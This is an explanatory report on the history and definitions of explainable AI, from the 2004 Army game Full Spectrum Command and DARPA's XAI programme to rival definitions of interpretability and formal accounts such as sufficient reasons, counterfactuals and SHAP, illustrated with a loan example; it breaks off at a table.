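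Van Lent and colleagues thought it would be unwieldy to attach a written reason to each task, because somebody would have to do extra work every time a task was added or changed. They preferred the approach Swartout had taken in XPLAIN. People would write down the principles behind infantry tactics, and an automated planner would use them to work out how to accomplish a given mission. To answer a "why" question, the system would retrace the planner's steps. Behaviour and explanation would be guaranteed to match because they came from the same source. Van Lent and colleagues also expected that the same principles would apply to many missions, that people could check the resulting behaviour more easily, and that the soldiers would be less predictable because the planner might find several ways to reach a goal.

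The guarantee is valuable, but it means only that the explanation matches the program. The principles could still be wrong. The Army's experts had already disagreed about how to interpret doctrine for the existing tasks, and they might have found it even harder to agree on the underlying principles.

The group did begin to connect planners to the game, but at too high a level to answer the question about the perimeter. In *A Tactical and Strategic AI Interface for Real-Time Strategy Games*, van Lent, Carpenter and colleagues describe an interface through which a planner could fill in the execution matrix instead of a human. The smallest units of such a plan are the platoon's tasks, such as clearing a building. A record of the planning might therefore explain why 2nd platoon had to clear the building, but the steps inside *clear-building* would remain a fixed procedure. A second interface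 would let researchers replace the program that carried out those steps, an "ad-hoc" system in the paper's words, with others such as Soar.

### Explaining simulators that other people had built

For the successor systems of 2005 and 2006, the team at the Institute for Creative Technologies wanted a single explanation system that would work with several military simulators. Most of the simulators already existed, so the team faced a problem that Swartout had avoided by rebuilding the digitalis program to be explainable. Core and colleagues criticise the 2004 system for being tied to one AI and for not applying the lessons of expert systems. The second criticism is a little harsh, because the 2004 paper ended by proposing Swartout's own remedy, but it is accurate about the software itself.

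Gomboc and colleagues rebuilt the system to work with both Full Spectrum Command and the OneSAF Objective System, another Army simulator. From each simulator, it needed the definitions of all the behaviours, the starting scenario, and the state of the simulated world as it changed. Users could now question individual soldiers about their health, weapons, targets and rules of engagement, as well as about their unit's task. But Gomboc and colleagues point out the "total absence of why-style questions" in a chart that matches the available information to the questions it could support.

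In their main example, a fire team is about to clear a room, and one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire before the others enter. The simulator stored this as a fixed sequence, with the grenade before the entry and no mention of enemy fire. The explanation system therefore could not explain why the soldier threw the grenade or identify what else would have served the purpose. It would have needed each action's goal, required conditions and effects in a form that another program could read. Gomboc and colleagues recommend that simulator designers include this information from the start, because adding it later requires extensive revision.

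They also found that a complete and accurate log can mislead. In one 0.002-second stretch of the Full Spectrum Command log, the program created a task and updated it four times. It was only filling in the details of a new task, but an explanation that followed the log literally would have described a soldier who kept changing his mind. The simulators calculated routes with variants of A*, a standard search algorithm, and Gomboc and colleagues doubted that even a full record of the search would give a compelling explanation, because people don't find their way like that. Both cases are reasons not to treat a trace as an explanation, even an accurate one.

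How the system could describe even a soldier's location depended on the information the simulator supplied. For Full Spectrum Command, it could give only three coordinates, but for OneSAF it had landmarks and could give the soldier's distance and direction from the target. Both descriptions were accurate, but the one using landmarks was much more useful to a trainee.

The OneSAF simulator did not log which larger task a unit was performing, so the researchers recorded by hand when each phase of the mission started and ended, then looked up the task in the original plan. They acknowledge that this gives wrong answers if events depart from the plan, for example when a unit has to withdraw. A player could not tell such an answer from one that came from the log.

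In the sample dialogue that Lane and colleagues published, the user first asks about an enemy soldier called Gligoric, who is unhurt at 2 minutes 26 seconds. The system says that at 4:16 he is withdrawing, but when the user asks about his health at the same moment, it says he has been killed. It seems to have looked up the two facts separately without checking whether they conflict. The user then turns to Private Evans on the other side, goes back to 2:32 and learns that he was shooting at a target 125 metres from one of the doors of a post office. The user presumably suspects that Evans's unit had something to do with Gligoric's death, but has to put the story together alone. Lane and colleagues point out that evidence for learning through this kind of unguided discovery is weak, so they were designing an automated tutor to direct the questioning.

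They also describe a kind of "why" question that information about tasks can't answer. For example, a unit stops in the middle of its task because it is under fire, which happened because the player failed to provide cover earlier. A player trying to decide whether to blame the AI or the order would need this answer most.

The 2004 game answered five types of question, but the researchers knew of many more. In *Explaining Intelligent Behavior in Military Simulations for Analysis and Tutoring*, van Lent, Core and colleagues mention a master list of more than a hundred general types, which they had compiled from recordings of after-action reviews, discussions with military experts and work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

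### A doctor who could explain why the negotiation failed

Core and colleagues moved away from combat to produce the first system in this series that answered "why" questions. In the Virtual Humans simulator, the student plays an Army captain who has to persuade a doctor to move a clinic out of an area where the Army is planning an operation. The program represents the doctor's trust in the captain as a product of familiarity, credibility and solidarity (a feeling of shared goals).

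In the sample session, the captain warns the doctor that the clinic is not safe. The doctor asks whether the Army is going to attack, and the captain says yes. The doctor then refuses to move and ends the conversation. Afterwards, the tutor tells the student to find out what went wrong by questioning the doctor. The student asks why the negotiation failed, and the answer is that the doctor no longer trusted the captain. A further question reveals that solidarity fell because the captain was committing to an act the doctor did not want. Put together, the answers give this path:

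*admission of an attack → less solidarity → less trust → failed negotiation*

This explanation is much closer to the 2004 ideal than anything in Full Spectrum Command. It shows how something the student did led, through the program's rules, to the doctor's behaviour. Any student would also understand its terms, since people talk about trust in everyday life.

The team's method for producing these answers is less impressive. The doctor's reasoning used hundreds of rules, and the team covered only those about trust. They linked each of these rules to an English paraphrase, so the explanation was stored text, which Swartout had warned might stop matching the program. Core and colleagues recognise this risk in general terms and describe three ways of getting a simulator's behaviour into an explanation system. When the simulator already represents goals, conditions and effects, a program can import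 them automatically, and the explanations stay up to date. When the simulator uses rules, people first have to mark which parts are real conditions and which are bookkeeping. When the behaviour exists only as procedures, people have to write a separate description and revise it after every change.

For the doctor's physical actions, such as treating patients, the simulator did contain conditions and effects, and importing them revealed several errors in the simulator. As with XPLAIN and the thyroid disease, making a program explainable exposed faults that running it had not. The system itself was still a prototype that worked with one sample conversation, and the team had not yet evaluated whether it helped students learn.

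### Who coined "explainable AI"

Surveys often credit the 2004 paper with coining a term, but they differ on which one. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) credits it with the term "explainability". *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) credits it with the term "XAI". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits it with the first use of the abbreviation, relying on a 2019 review by Carvalho and colleagues.

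The claim about "explainability" is wrong, at least as a claim about this paper, because the word does not appear in it. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso write "explainable", "explain" and "explanation". Core and colleagues used "explainability" in 2006, calling it essential in training games, though others may have used it long before.

The claims about the name and its abbreviation are better supported. The 2004 paper has "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" in its title and uses both "Explainable AI" and "XAI" in its text. Word Spy, a website that records new words, cites a sentence from the paper as its earliest example of XAI, but there may be earlier uses that nobody has found. The project may also have used the name for some time before the paper, since soldiers were already playing test versions of the game in 2002.

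Van Lent and his co-authors introduced the name "explainable AI" in passing in 2004, as that of a feature in a game, and did not claim to have coined it. Two years later, Core and colleagues wrote that van Lent's team had "coined the term" to describe what their system did. Van Lent also co-authored the later paper, so he was in a position to know whether his team had made up the name, but he could not have known for certain that nobody else had used it first.

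The Explainable Expert Systems project already had the adjective "explainable" in its name. Moore and Paris had been working on that project for several years when they published *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991). Since expert systems are a kind of AI, going from "explainable expert system" to "explainable AI" was a small step, and someone else could easily have taken it independently.

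The idea is older still. *XAI for Cybersecurity* notes that researchers studied explanation in expert systems long before the word existed, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* repeats a claim that traces the concept to John McCarthy's proposals of 1958. A short history of transparency and explainability in AI by Mihály Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, starts with work on understandable computers in the 1980s and does not mention the Army game. On the available evidence, the Full Spectrum Command paper contains the earliest known use in print of "explainable AI" and "XAI" as names, but it did not originate the word "explainability" or the idea.

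The meaning of the name has also changed since then. Word Spy defines XAI as AI based on machine learning that lets people understand how it reaches its results. Full Spectrum Command does not fit this definition, even though a sentence about its simulated soldiers is the site's earliest citation. The site's other citations date from 2016 and 2017. By then DARPA, the American defence research agency, was using the name for a programme on learned models. These models have no hand-written tasks that an explanation could list.

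## The 2017 definition of interpretability and its rivals

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The programme had the same name as the question menu in Full Spectrum Command but dealt with a harder problem, because the parts of a learned model have no names that could be printed in an answer. The game's developers had named each task, such as *clear-building*, when they wrote it, so the game could print those names in its answers.

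The lender's rule shows this on a small scale. A learned model could make the same decisions by giving two points for a high income, one for a clean payment record and one for a long time in the job, then approving anyone with at least three. Training only has to produce the numbers 2, 1, 1 and 3. None of these numbers means "the payment record is clean OR the job is long", although the model behaves as if it contained that condition. A person can work out the condition from four numbers, but a deep network may have billions, and most of them apply to unnamed results of earlier calculations rather than to named inputs such as income.

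### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* invited proposals for a research programme in August 2016. David Gunning managed the programme and David Aha led its evaluation. Their paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, defines explainable AI as AI systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future.

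The slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) list six questions that users have about such a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it and how to correct an error. The menu in Full Spectrum Command had none of these questions. Only the first two call for anything like the chain of reasoning that van Lent and colleagues had described. A user could learn when a system tends to fail from a table of its past errors, without learning how it works.

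DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. A typical user would be an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to follow up. The document also states that research teams did not need to tailor explanations to the user's expertise.

Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams worked on helping analysts sort images, video and text, some on helping operators manage autonomous vehicles and simulated agents, and some on both. Gunning and Aha describe three strategies. The first, "deep explanation", meant changing a neural network so that it learned features people could describe, or adding a part that generated explanations. The second was to train models with a more readable structure from the start.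 The third, "model induction", meant experimenting with a finished model, even a black box, and inferring an approximate model that people could read.

The plan assumed that the most accurate methods are usually the hardest to explain, which Rudin disputes. Gunning and Aha illustrate this assumed trade-off with a graph they call notional, so it does not plot measured data.

Several teams tried to supply the missing names. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could identify an object as a bicycle and give its two wheels and handlebars as the reason. A team at Oregon State University used a second network to extract a small set of internal features from the network being explained, and experts attached descriptions to them. The team at Charles River Analytics instead started from concepts that users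 already had and looked for how a network represented them. It then included or removed each concept to see what changed, much as Debrief had done with facts about an aircraft.

In the Army game, the same developers named each task and wrote the code that carried it out. In these projects, someone names a part after the model has learned it, and the name may be wrong. If a neuron labelled "wheel" also responds to dinner plates, the system will sometimes give a fluent explanation that mentions wheels when there are none.

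Another option under deep explanation was to train a second network to write explanations, much as other networks learn to write captions. Gunning and Aha note that this second network need not identify the original network's features. It might produce a sentence like one in Gunning's slides, which says that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. A reader can check that the bird has the spot, but not whether the original network used it. Such an explanation would satisfy the 2017 phrase about understandable terms, but it is not the chain of reasoning that the 2004 paper required.

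DARPA planned more thorough tests than the game's developers had been able to run. People would do the same task with a system that explained every decision, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a conventional system. The teams would measure whether users were satisfied, understood the system, did the task better and trusted the system when they should. The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018. Gunning and Aha report that a Rutgers University team made people's reasoning about a model more accurate by using well-chosen examples as explanations, but they give no figures.

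### Whether the game influenced what came later

There is little evidence of any influence beyond the name. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite neither van Lent nor DARPA. Gunning and Aha do not cite van Lent either, and they explain the name without mentioning the game. They say DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted to make AI easier to understand through effective explanations, and because the programme drew on the psychology of explanation.

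Gunning and Aha describe the earlier systems in a few lines, as programs that reasoned by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps. They say these systems were too brittle for the real world, and that a summary of a system's inner workings did not give users enough understanding. Clancey and Swartout had already made the second criticism. Gunning and Aha also cite a 2018 article on explaining deep networks that Clancey co-wrote.

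In a diagram of the problem with autonomous vehicles, Gunning shows the system explaining its behaviour in an after-action review, after which the operator decides which tasks to delegate next time. This is close to how players used Full Spectrum Command, but after-action reviews were normal practice in the Army, so DARPA did not need the game to learn about them. People at DARPA may well have known the 2004 paper, but the shared name and setting do not show that they took anything from it.

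### The 2017 definition, word by word

The best-known definition of interpretability in machine learning comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who took most of it from a dictionary. Merriam-Webster, which they consulted in February 2017, defines "interpret" as "to explain or to present in understandable terms". They define interpretability as the *ability* to do this, and add the words "to a human".

The dictionary entry describes something people do, as when a critic interprets a poem. Turning the verb into an "ability" leaves it unclear who or what has the ability. Elsewhere in the paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim write of a system that can explain its reasoning, which suggests that the system has it. But they also count explanations that an analyst produces for a black box after training, and in that case the ability seems to belong to the analyst or the method. This ambiguity matters when someone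 calls a model uninterpretable, because a better method might make it interpretable without any change to the model.

The definition also doesn't specify whether the thing to explain is one decision, the whole model, the training algorithm or the data. Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss several of these later, so they seem to have left the definition broad on purpose, but two people can both follow it and explain different things.

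"To explain" is the weakest part of the definition, because it makes interpretability depend on explanation and then leaves explanation undefined, as Doshi-Velez and Kim admit. They mention some candidate definitions of explanation from philosophy and psychology but don't choose between them. On one view, an explanation is like a logical proof, in which the event being explained follows from general laws and particular facts. On another, it gives some sense of the mechanism.

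Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to work towards a definition from data. They imagine a large table in which each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might hold the results of doctors who used a small decision tree to identify pneumonia patients under 30. An algorithm would then look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern of results, much as a film service infers tastes from ratings. Those factors would show what makes an explanation work for a given kind of task. This is a sensible way to study a term that is hard to define, but they acknowledge that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application, and that someone would still have to interpret the factors.

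Because of the word "or", a readable model counts as interpretable without a separate explanation. A lender that hands over its rule has already presented the model in understandable terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim confirm this reading by saying that a good test should work whether the explanation "is the model itself" or something an analyst produces for a black box. The 2004 wording fits a readable model less well, since it requires a chain from a particular order to a particular act. A regulator who has the lender's rule can build that chain for any applicant, but doing so is a further step.

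### When people need an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think that every system needs to be interpretable. They give the examples of programs that choose advertisements, sort mail by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding, all of which work without human intervention or explanation. In their view, explanation is unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use enough to trust it, even if it isn't perfect.

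"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that the need for explanation comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that the problem as stated leaves out something that matters. The paper distinguishes this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and allow for it, but nobody can calculate the effect of a goal that is missing from the problem.

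In the lending example, the algorithm that found the loan rule minimised its errors on past loans plus a penalty for each condition, with no term for fairness. Suppose that many applicants with a short time in their job are parents who have just returned to work. Nothing in that sum penalises the condition about job length for its effect on them, and the algorithm's score on past loans will not reveal a problem. Someone who reads the rule can notice the condition and ask whether the lender wants it.

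Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several other situations of this kind. Scientists want knowledge from a model but can't write down in advance what would count as knowledge. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complicated system might be dangerous. A clinic may optimise its patients' cholesterol and forget to ask whether they will keep taking the drug. And two precisely stated goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, can still conflict in ways that nobody fully understands.

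A year earlier, Lipton had traced the demand for interpretability to a similar gap between what a training algorithm optimises and what people care about once the model is in use. He gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although developers can usually optimise only productivity directly.

This is a good argument for why designers and auditors need explanations. It also implies that the need for explanation should shrink as people learn to state their goals exactly, because they can then test for those goals directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that researchers have given fairness and privacy formal definitions, which allowed them to study both rigorously without interpretability.

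The exemption for well-tested systems is harder to apply. The pneumonia model shows that tests on past data are not enough, and a new system can build a long record of safe use only after someone has taken the risk of using it.

The argument also fits the refused applicant less well than the lender. Even if the lender had specified its problem perfectly and the rule was fair, the applicant might still want to know why the lender refused the loan, in order to dispute a wrong entry in the payment record. Doshi-Velez and Kim could reply that a wrong entry is one more thing the lender failed to allow for, but an applicant's claim to an answer doesn't seem to depend on whether the lender made a mistake. Lipton comes closer to what the applicant needs. Discussing European rules on automated decisions, he concludes that a useful explanation would have to offer clear, falsifiable reasoning and some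 way to contest it and change the decision.

### What the rival definitions add

Lipton's paper came out before the 2017 definition, and the paper that proposed the definition doesn't cite it. His argument amounts to an objection to any single definition, because he says "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. Some concern transparency, or how the model works. A model may be transparent because a person can step through all of it, as with the loan rule, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton separates these forms of transparency from post hoc explanations, which can be useful without revealing how the model works.

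A model can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a training algorithm that mathematicians understand well, but no person could step through the model's calculations. Even a part that seems to have a clear meaning can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton also notes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work from raw data whose meaning is plain. Whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks therefore depends on which sense is meant, and Lipton asks authors to commit to a specific definition whenever they make a claim about interpretability.

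That is good advice, but the 2017 definition does not follow it. The definition is broad enough to cover a readable model, a labelled part of a model and a post hoc explanation, which may be why so many later authors could keep it and add their own conditions.

In his 2017 survey of social science research on explanation, Tim Miller treats interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Under this definition, a pleasant sentence with no connection to the decision would no longer be enough. But a decision may not have a single cause. The refused applicant had a high income, a blemished payment record and a short time in the job, and changing either of the last two would have led to approval. One observer might call the payment record the cause, and another the short time in the job. Miller's wording is also less helpful to a regulator who wants to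 understand the lender's whole policy rather than a particular decision.

Guidotti and colleagues require an explanation to be comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the model. How much protection the accuracy requirement offers depends on what counts as accurate. For example, the proxy "approve anyone with a high income" is easy to understand and agrees with the loan rule on seven of the eight kinds of applicant. The one it gets wrong is the applicant with a high income whom the lender refused, who is also the person most likely to ask for an explanation.

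In 2019, James Murdoch and colleagues defined interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model. What counts as relevant depends on the audience and the question. Their definition also covers knowledge about the data, so a lender has interpreted its model successfully if it learns from the model that people who have held their jobs for a long time tend to repay loans. An applicant who was refused a loan learns much less from the same fact, because a general tendency doesn't explain why the lender refused them.

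In 2020, Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined an explainable AI as one that produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. A printed rule may therefore meet the definition for the regulator but not for the applicant. DARPA, by contrast, had told its teams that they did not need to adapt explanations to the user's expertise, although it had already chosen one broad type of user. Like the 2017 phrase, the 2020 definition emphasises clarity and does not explicitly require accuracy.

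In 2021, Merry and colleagues defined explainability by a language and a purpose as well as an audience, and in 2025 they added a formal test of whether a model is explainable. In the loan example, the audience might be the applicant, the language plain English and the purpose a successful second application. For the regulator, the language could be the rule itself and the purpose a check for discrimination. Their definition leaves readers less to guess than any of the others, and it makes it harder to call a model explainable without saying to whom and for what purpose.

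The table compares the definitions in order of date. The last column shows whether each one would count a clear and courteous sentence with no connection to the model as an explanation, a test from the beginning of the report.

| Source | What it asks for | What it adds to the 2017 phrase | Does the false sentence pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A specific meaning for each claim | Separate ideas of transparency and post hoc explanation | Depends on the meaning chosen |
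| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Explaining or presenting in understandable terms to a human | – | Yes, by the letter |
| Miller | Understanding the cause of a decision | Cause, and a scale of more or less | No |
| Guidotti and colleagues | A comprehensible and accurate proxy | Accuracy | No |
| Gunning and Aha | The system's rationale, strengths, weaknesses and future behaviour | Knowing what the system will do next | No |
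| Murdoch and colleagues | Relevant knowledge from a model | Relevance, and knowledge about the data | No |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Details or reasons that make the system clear | A given audience | Perhaps, by the letter |
| Merry and colleagues | A stated audience, language and purpose | Language and purpose | A separate formal test decides |

Most of the definitions that rule out the false sentence do so with one word, such as "cause", "accurate" or "knowledge". None of those words comes with a way to measure what it describes, so two researchers could accept the same definition and still disagree about whether an explanation meets it.

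### Research without an agreed definition

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have developed explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for. They want the field to prioritize definitions, testable claims and evaluation. Their criticism applies to post hoc methods presented as useful to someone, not to research that studies the inside of models for its own sake.

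Moshkovitz and colleagues draw their evidence partly from a count of papers at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers on other subjects, which left 617. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and only 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. About 20% were mainly theoretical, but a closer look by the researchers found that the theory usually concerned something peripheral to explanation.

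The finding that most papers propose methods is more secure than the 11% figure for formal definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% hardly affects the conclusion that most papers propose methods. But it is as large as the share of papers with a formal definition, so the real share could be well below or above 11%. That share also varied between conferences, from 7% at NeurIPS in 2023 to 16% at ICML in the same year. A further check on two neighbouring conferences in 2025 found even fewer formal definitions, with none at CVPR (computer vision) and about 4% at ACL (language).

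The wording of the questions also affects the count, because the language model looked for a *mathematical* definition. A paper that carefully defined its terms in words would have counted as having none, and every verbal definition in the table above would have failed in the same way. The sample also includes methods that the paper does not criticise. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "XAI" for post hoc methods and treat readable models as something else, but about half of the papers they counted claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter claimed to be mainly about post hoc explanation. The 77% therefore includes many new readable models.

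Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only readable models, and the main results exclude them. The remaining 34 "researchers and practitioners" were mostly researchers, since 24 worked at universities and only six in industry.

When asked about a recent project, 20 of the 34 respondents said they had wanted to understand patterns in their data, a goal closer to Murdoch's definition than to any of the others. The same number had wanted to increase trust, and 18 had wanted to find and fix faults in a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had called the need for a definition urgent, partly because of a European regulation due to take effect in 2018.

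Most respondents had used feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output, but they named 16 different techniques for doing this. Eighteen said they chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Ten mentioned rigorous research behind the method. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of these assumed the explanations were correct because the results matched what they expected.

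Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said that the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points, so the survey can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. It does suggest that people get some value from explanations without an agreed definition.

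The first objection that the paper tries to answer is that existing methods may be so flawed that refining them into a foundation would waste effort, and that researchers should drop them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods. They have in mind a framework of goals and tests that would also apply to future methods. This answers the objection fairly well, because someone who wants to discard bad methods needs a way to recognise them.

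Another objection is that new methods bring quick benefits while foundations take years. They answer that a solid theory would bring greater benefits in the end. That prediction may be right, but the survey's satisfied users are some evidence against it.

The last objection is that research on explanation might develop as deep learning did, where people first found what worked and the theory came later or has yet to arrive. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, since anyone could see predictions becoming more accurate, while research on explanation has no comparable measure. This is their best argument. It depends on the gap that Doshi-Velez and Kim left in 2017, because without some account of what an explanation has to achieve, researchers can produce many methods but cannot tell which are improvements.

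Moshkovitz and colleagues call a general definition of explanation the "holy grail" and do not expect one soon. They suggest defining particular types of explanation first, and they give counterfactual explanation as an example. Its precise goal is to find the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For the refused applicant, either a clean payment record or a longer time in the job would be such a change, and the lender can confirm either by running the model again. But a precise goal does not guarantee a useful explanation. If the model also used age, a counterfactual could match the model perfectly and still specify a lower age, which the applicant cannot act on.

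## Formal definitions of an explanation

Researchers have formally defined several kinds of explanation besides the counterfactual, including a set of facts that guarantees the output, a list of numbers that divides the output among the features, and a simple model that imitates the original near one input. These definitions differ on whether the refused applicant's high income had anything to do with the refusal.

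In the formulas below, x is the refused applicant, who has a high income, a blemished payment record and a short time in the job. The model's decision f(x) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

### Facts that guarantee the refusal

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the example of deducing the volume of a gas from the ideal gas law and observations such as its pressure. An explanation of the refusal can have the same form:

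- *Law:* the model approves an applicant only if the income is high and either the record is clean or the job is long.
- *Facts:* this applicant has a blemished record and a short time in the job.
- *Conclusion:* the model refuses the loan.

The lender's rule is not a law of nature, but it holds for every applicant without exception, which is all the deduction needs.

The loan example also shows two problems with the account. First, adding "the income is high" to the facts leaves the deduction valid, although the income did not contribute to the refusal. Second, anyone who knows the rule, the high income and the refusal can deduce that the payment record is blemished, but the refusal does not explain the record. According to *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), later philosophers criticised both Hempel's notion of relevance and his claim that explanations and predictions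 share the same logical structure. One of them, Wesley Salmon, wanted to bring causes back into the account.

For models with yes-or-no features, Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a definition that avoids both problems. A set S of the applicant's features is a *sufficient reason* for the decision if

*f(x′) = f(x) for every possible applicant x′ who has the same values as x on S,*

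and no smaller part of S would do. Because the set must be minimal, it cannot include irrelevant facts. And because it contains only inputs, the explanation always runs from the features to the decision.

The refused applicant's unclean record and short time in the job together guarantee a refusal, whatever the income. Neither fact guarantees a refusal without the other, even combined with the applicant's high income, because the model approves people with an unclean record if they have a high income and a long time in the job, and a clean record can make up for a short time in the job. The only sufficient reason is therefore {record unclean, job short}.

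*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that other papers call the same object a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation. "PI" stands for prime implicant, the concept from logic that the definition is based on. The definition resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's account but does not seem to derive from it. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) compares the history of explanation in philosophy with its history in AI and concludes that similar ideas emerged independently in both.

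A decision can have more than one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth imagine a college whose applicants must pass an entrance exam and must also have applied before, have high grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. Passing the exam and having applied before is one sufficient reason for admitting him, and passing the exam and having work experience is another. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with a single sufficient reason, such as the refused loan, so they would not say that the college admitted Greg "because" of either one.

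The full list of sufficient reasons can show a regulator bias that a single reason might not. Suppose the college also accepts a rich hometown in place of the other qualifications. Susan, who passed the exam and has high grades, comes from a rich town, but the college would have admitted her wherever she lived. Yet one sufficient reason for her admission is the exam plus the rich hometown, which shows that the college would favour some other applicant because of their town. Listing every reason may be impractical, though, because their number can grow exponentially, according to *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020).

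A sufficient reason identifies what about this applicant guaranteed the refusal, but it can mislead the applicant about what to do next. Someone who reads that the reasons were a blemished record and a short job may think that both have to change. A sufficient reason also leaves out why the lender has this rule, which is the gap Clancey found in MYCIN's rule about tetracycline. A program can only search for sufficient reasons if someone has translated the model into logic. Darwiche and Hirth report that researchers have done this for some types of neural network, which leaves out many others.

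### Changes that would have led to approval

In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) describe the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that every explanation answers a question comparing what happened with one or more alternatives. A loan applicant, for example, probably wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. Tim Miller's work on the social sciences, which Mattioli and colleagues cite, also emphasised that explanations are contrastive.

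Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed contrastive explanations for automated decisions, with European data-protection law in mind. A counterfactual explanation is

*the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) among all x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x),*

where d measures the distance between two applicants. The simplest choice is to count the features on which they differ. The refused applicant has three neighbours at a distance of one. The model also refuses the one with a low income, so the counterfactuals are the two changes already given in the previous section, a clean record and a long job. Finding them only requires running the model, so the method works even when nobody can see inside it.

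The counterfactuals mention the same two features as the sufficient reason because the two kinds of explanation are mathematically related. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision. They prove that each sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and that each contrastive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason.

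In the loan example, each contrastive explanation is a set of features that could lead to approval if changed. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every such set. The sets here are {record} and {job}, so the smallest sufficient reason is {record, job}. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general result that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation. Income appears in neither. In this setting, the deductive and contrastive accounts identify the same relevant features but group them differently.

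A contrastive explanation in this sense need not be the nearest counterfactual. In the example that showed the weakness in Debrief's method, an approved applicant has all three features in their favour, and the nearest change that leads to refusal is a low income. But {record, job} is also a contrastive explanation, because losing both would lead to refusal and losing either one alone would not.

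For the refused applicant, a counterfactual is the most practical of these explanations, but it assumes that everything else stays the same. An applicant told only "you needed a clean record" may clear it, take a pay cut, and be refused again without warning. The lender also has to choose which of the two counterfactuals to mention. An applicant who hears only about the job may wait years when they could have corrected the payment record in a month.

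### Dividing the decision among the features

SHAP, a popular version of feature attribution that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, comes from game theory rather than from a philosophical theory of explanation. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members, treating the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

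The Shapley value of feature i is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].*

Here d is the number of features, which is three for the loan. The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The term v(S) is the average decision for people who share the applicant's values on the features in S. The last bracket is the change in that average when those people must also share the applicant's value on feature i.

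| What someone knows about the applicant | Average decision |
|---|---|
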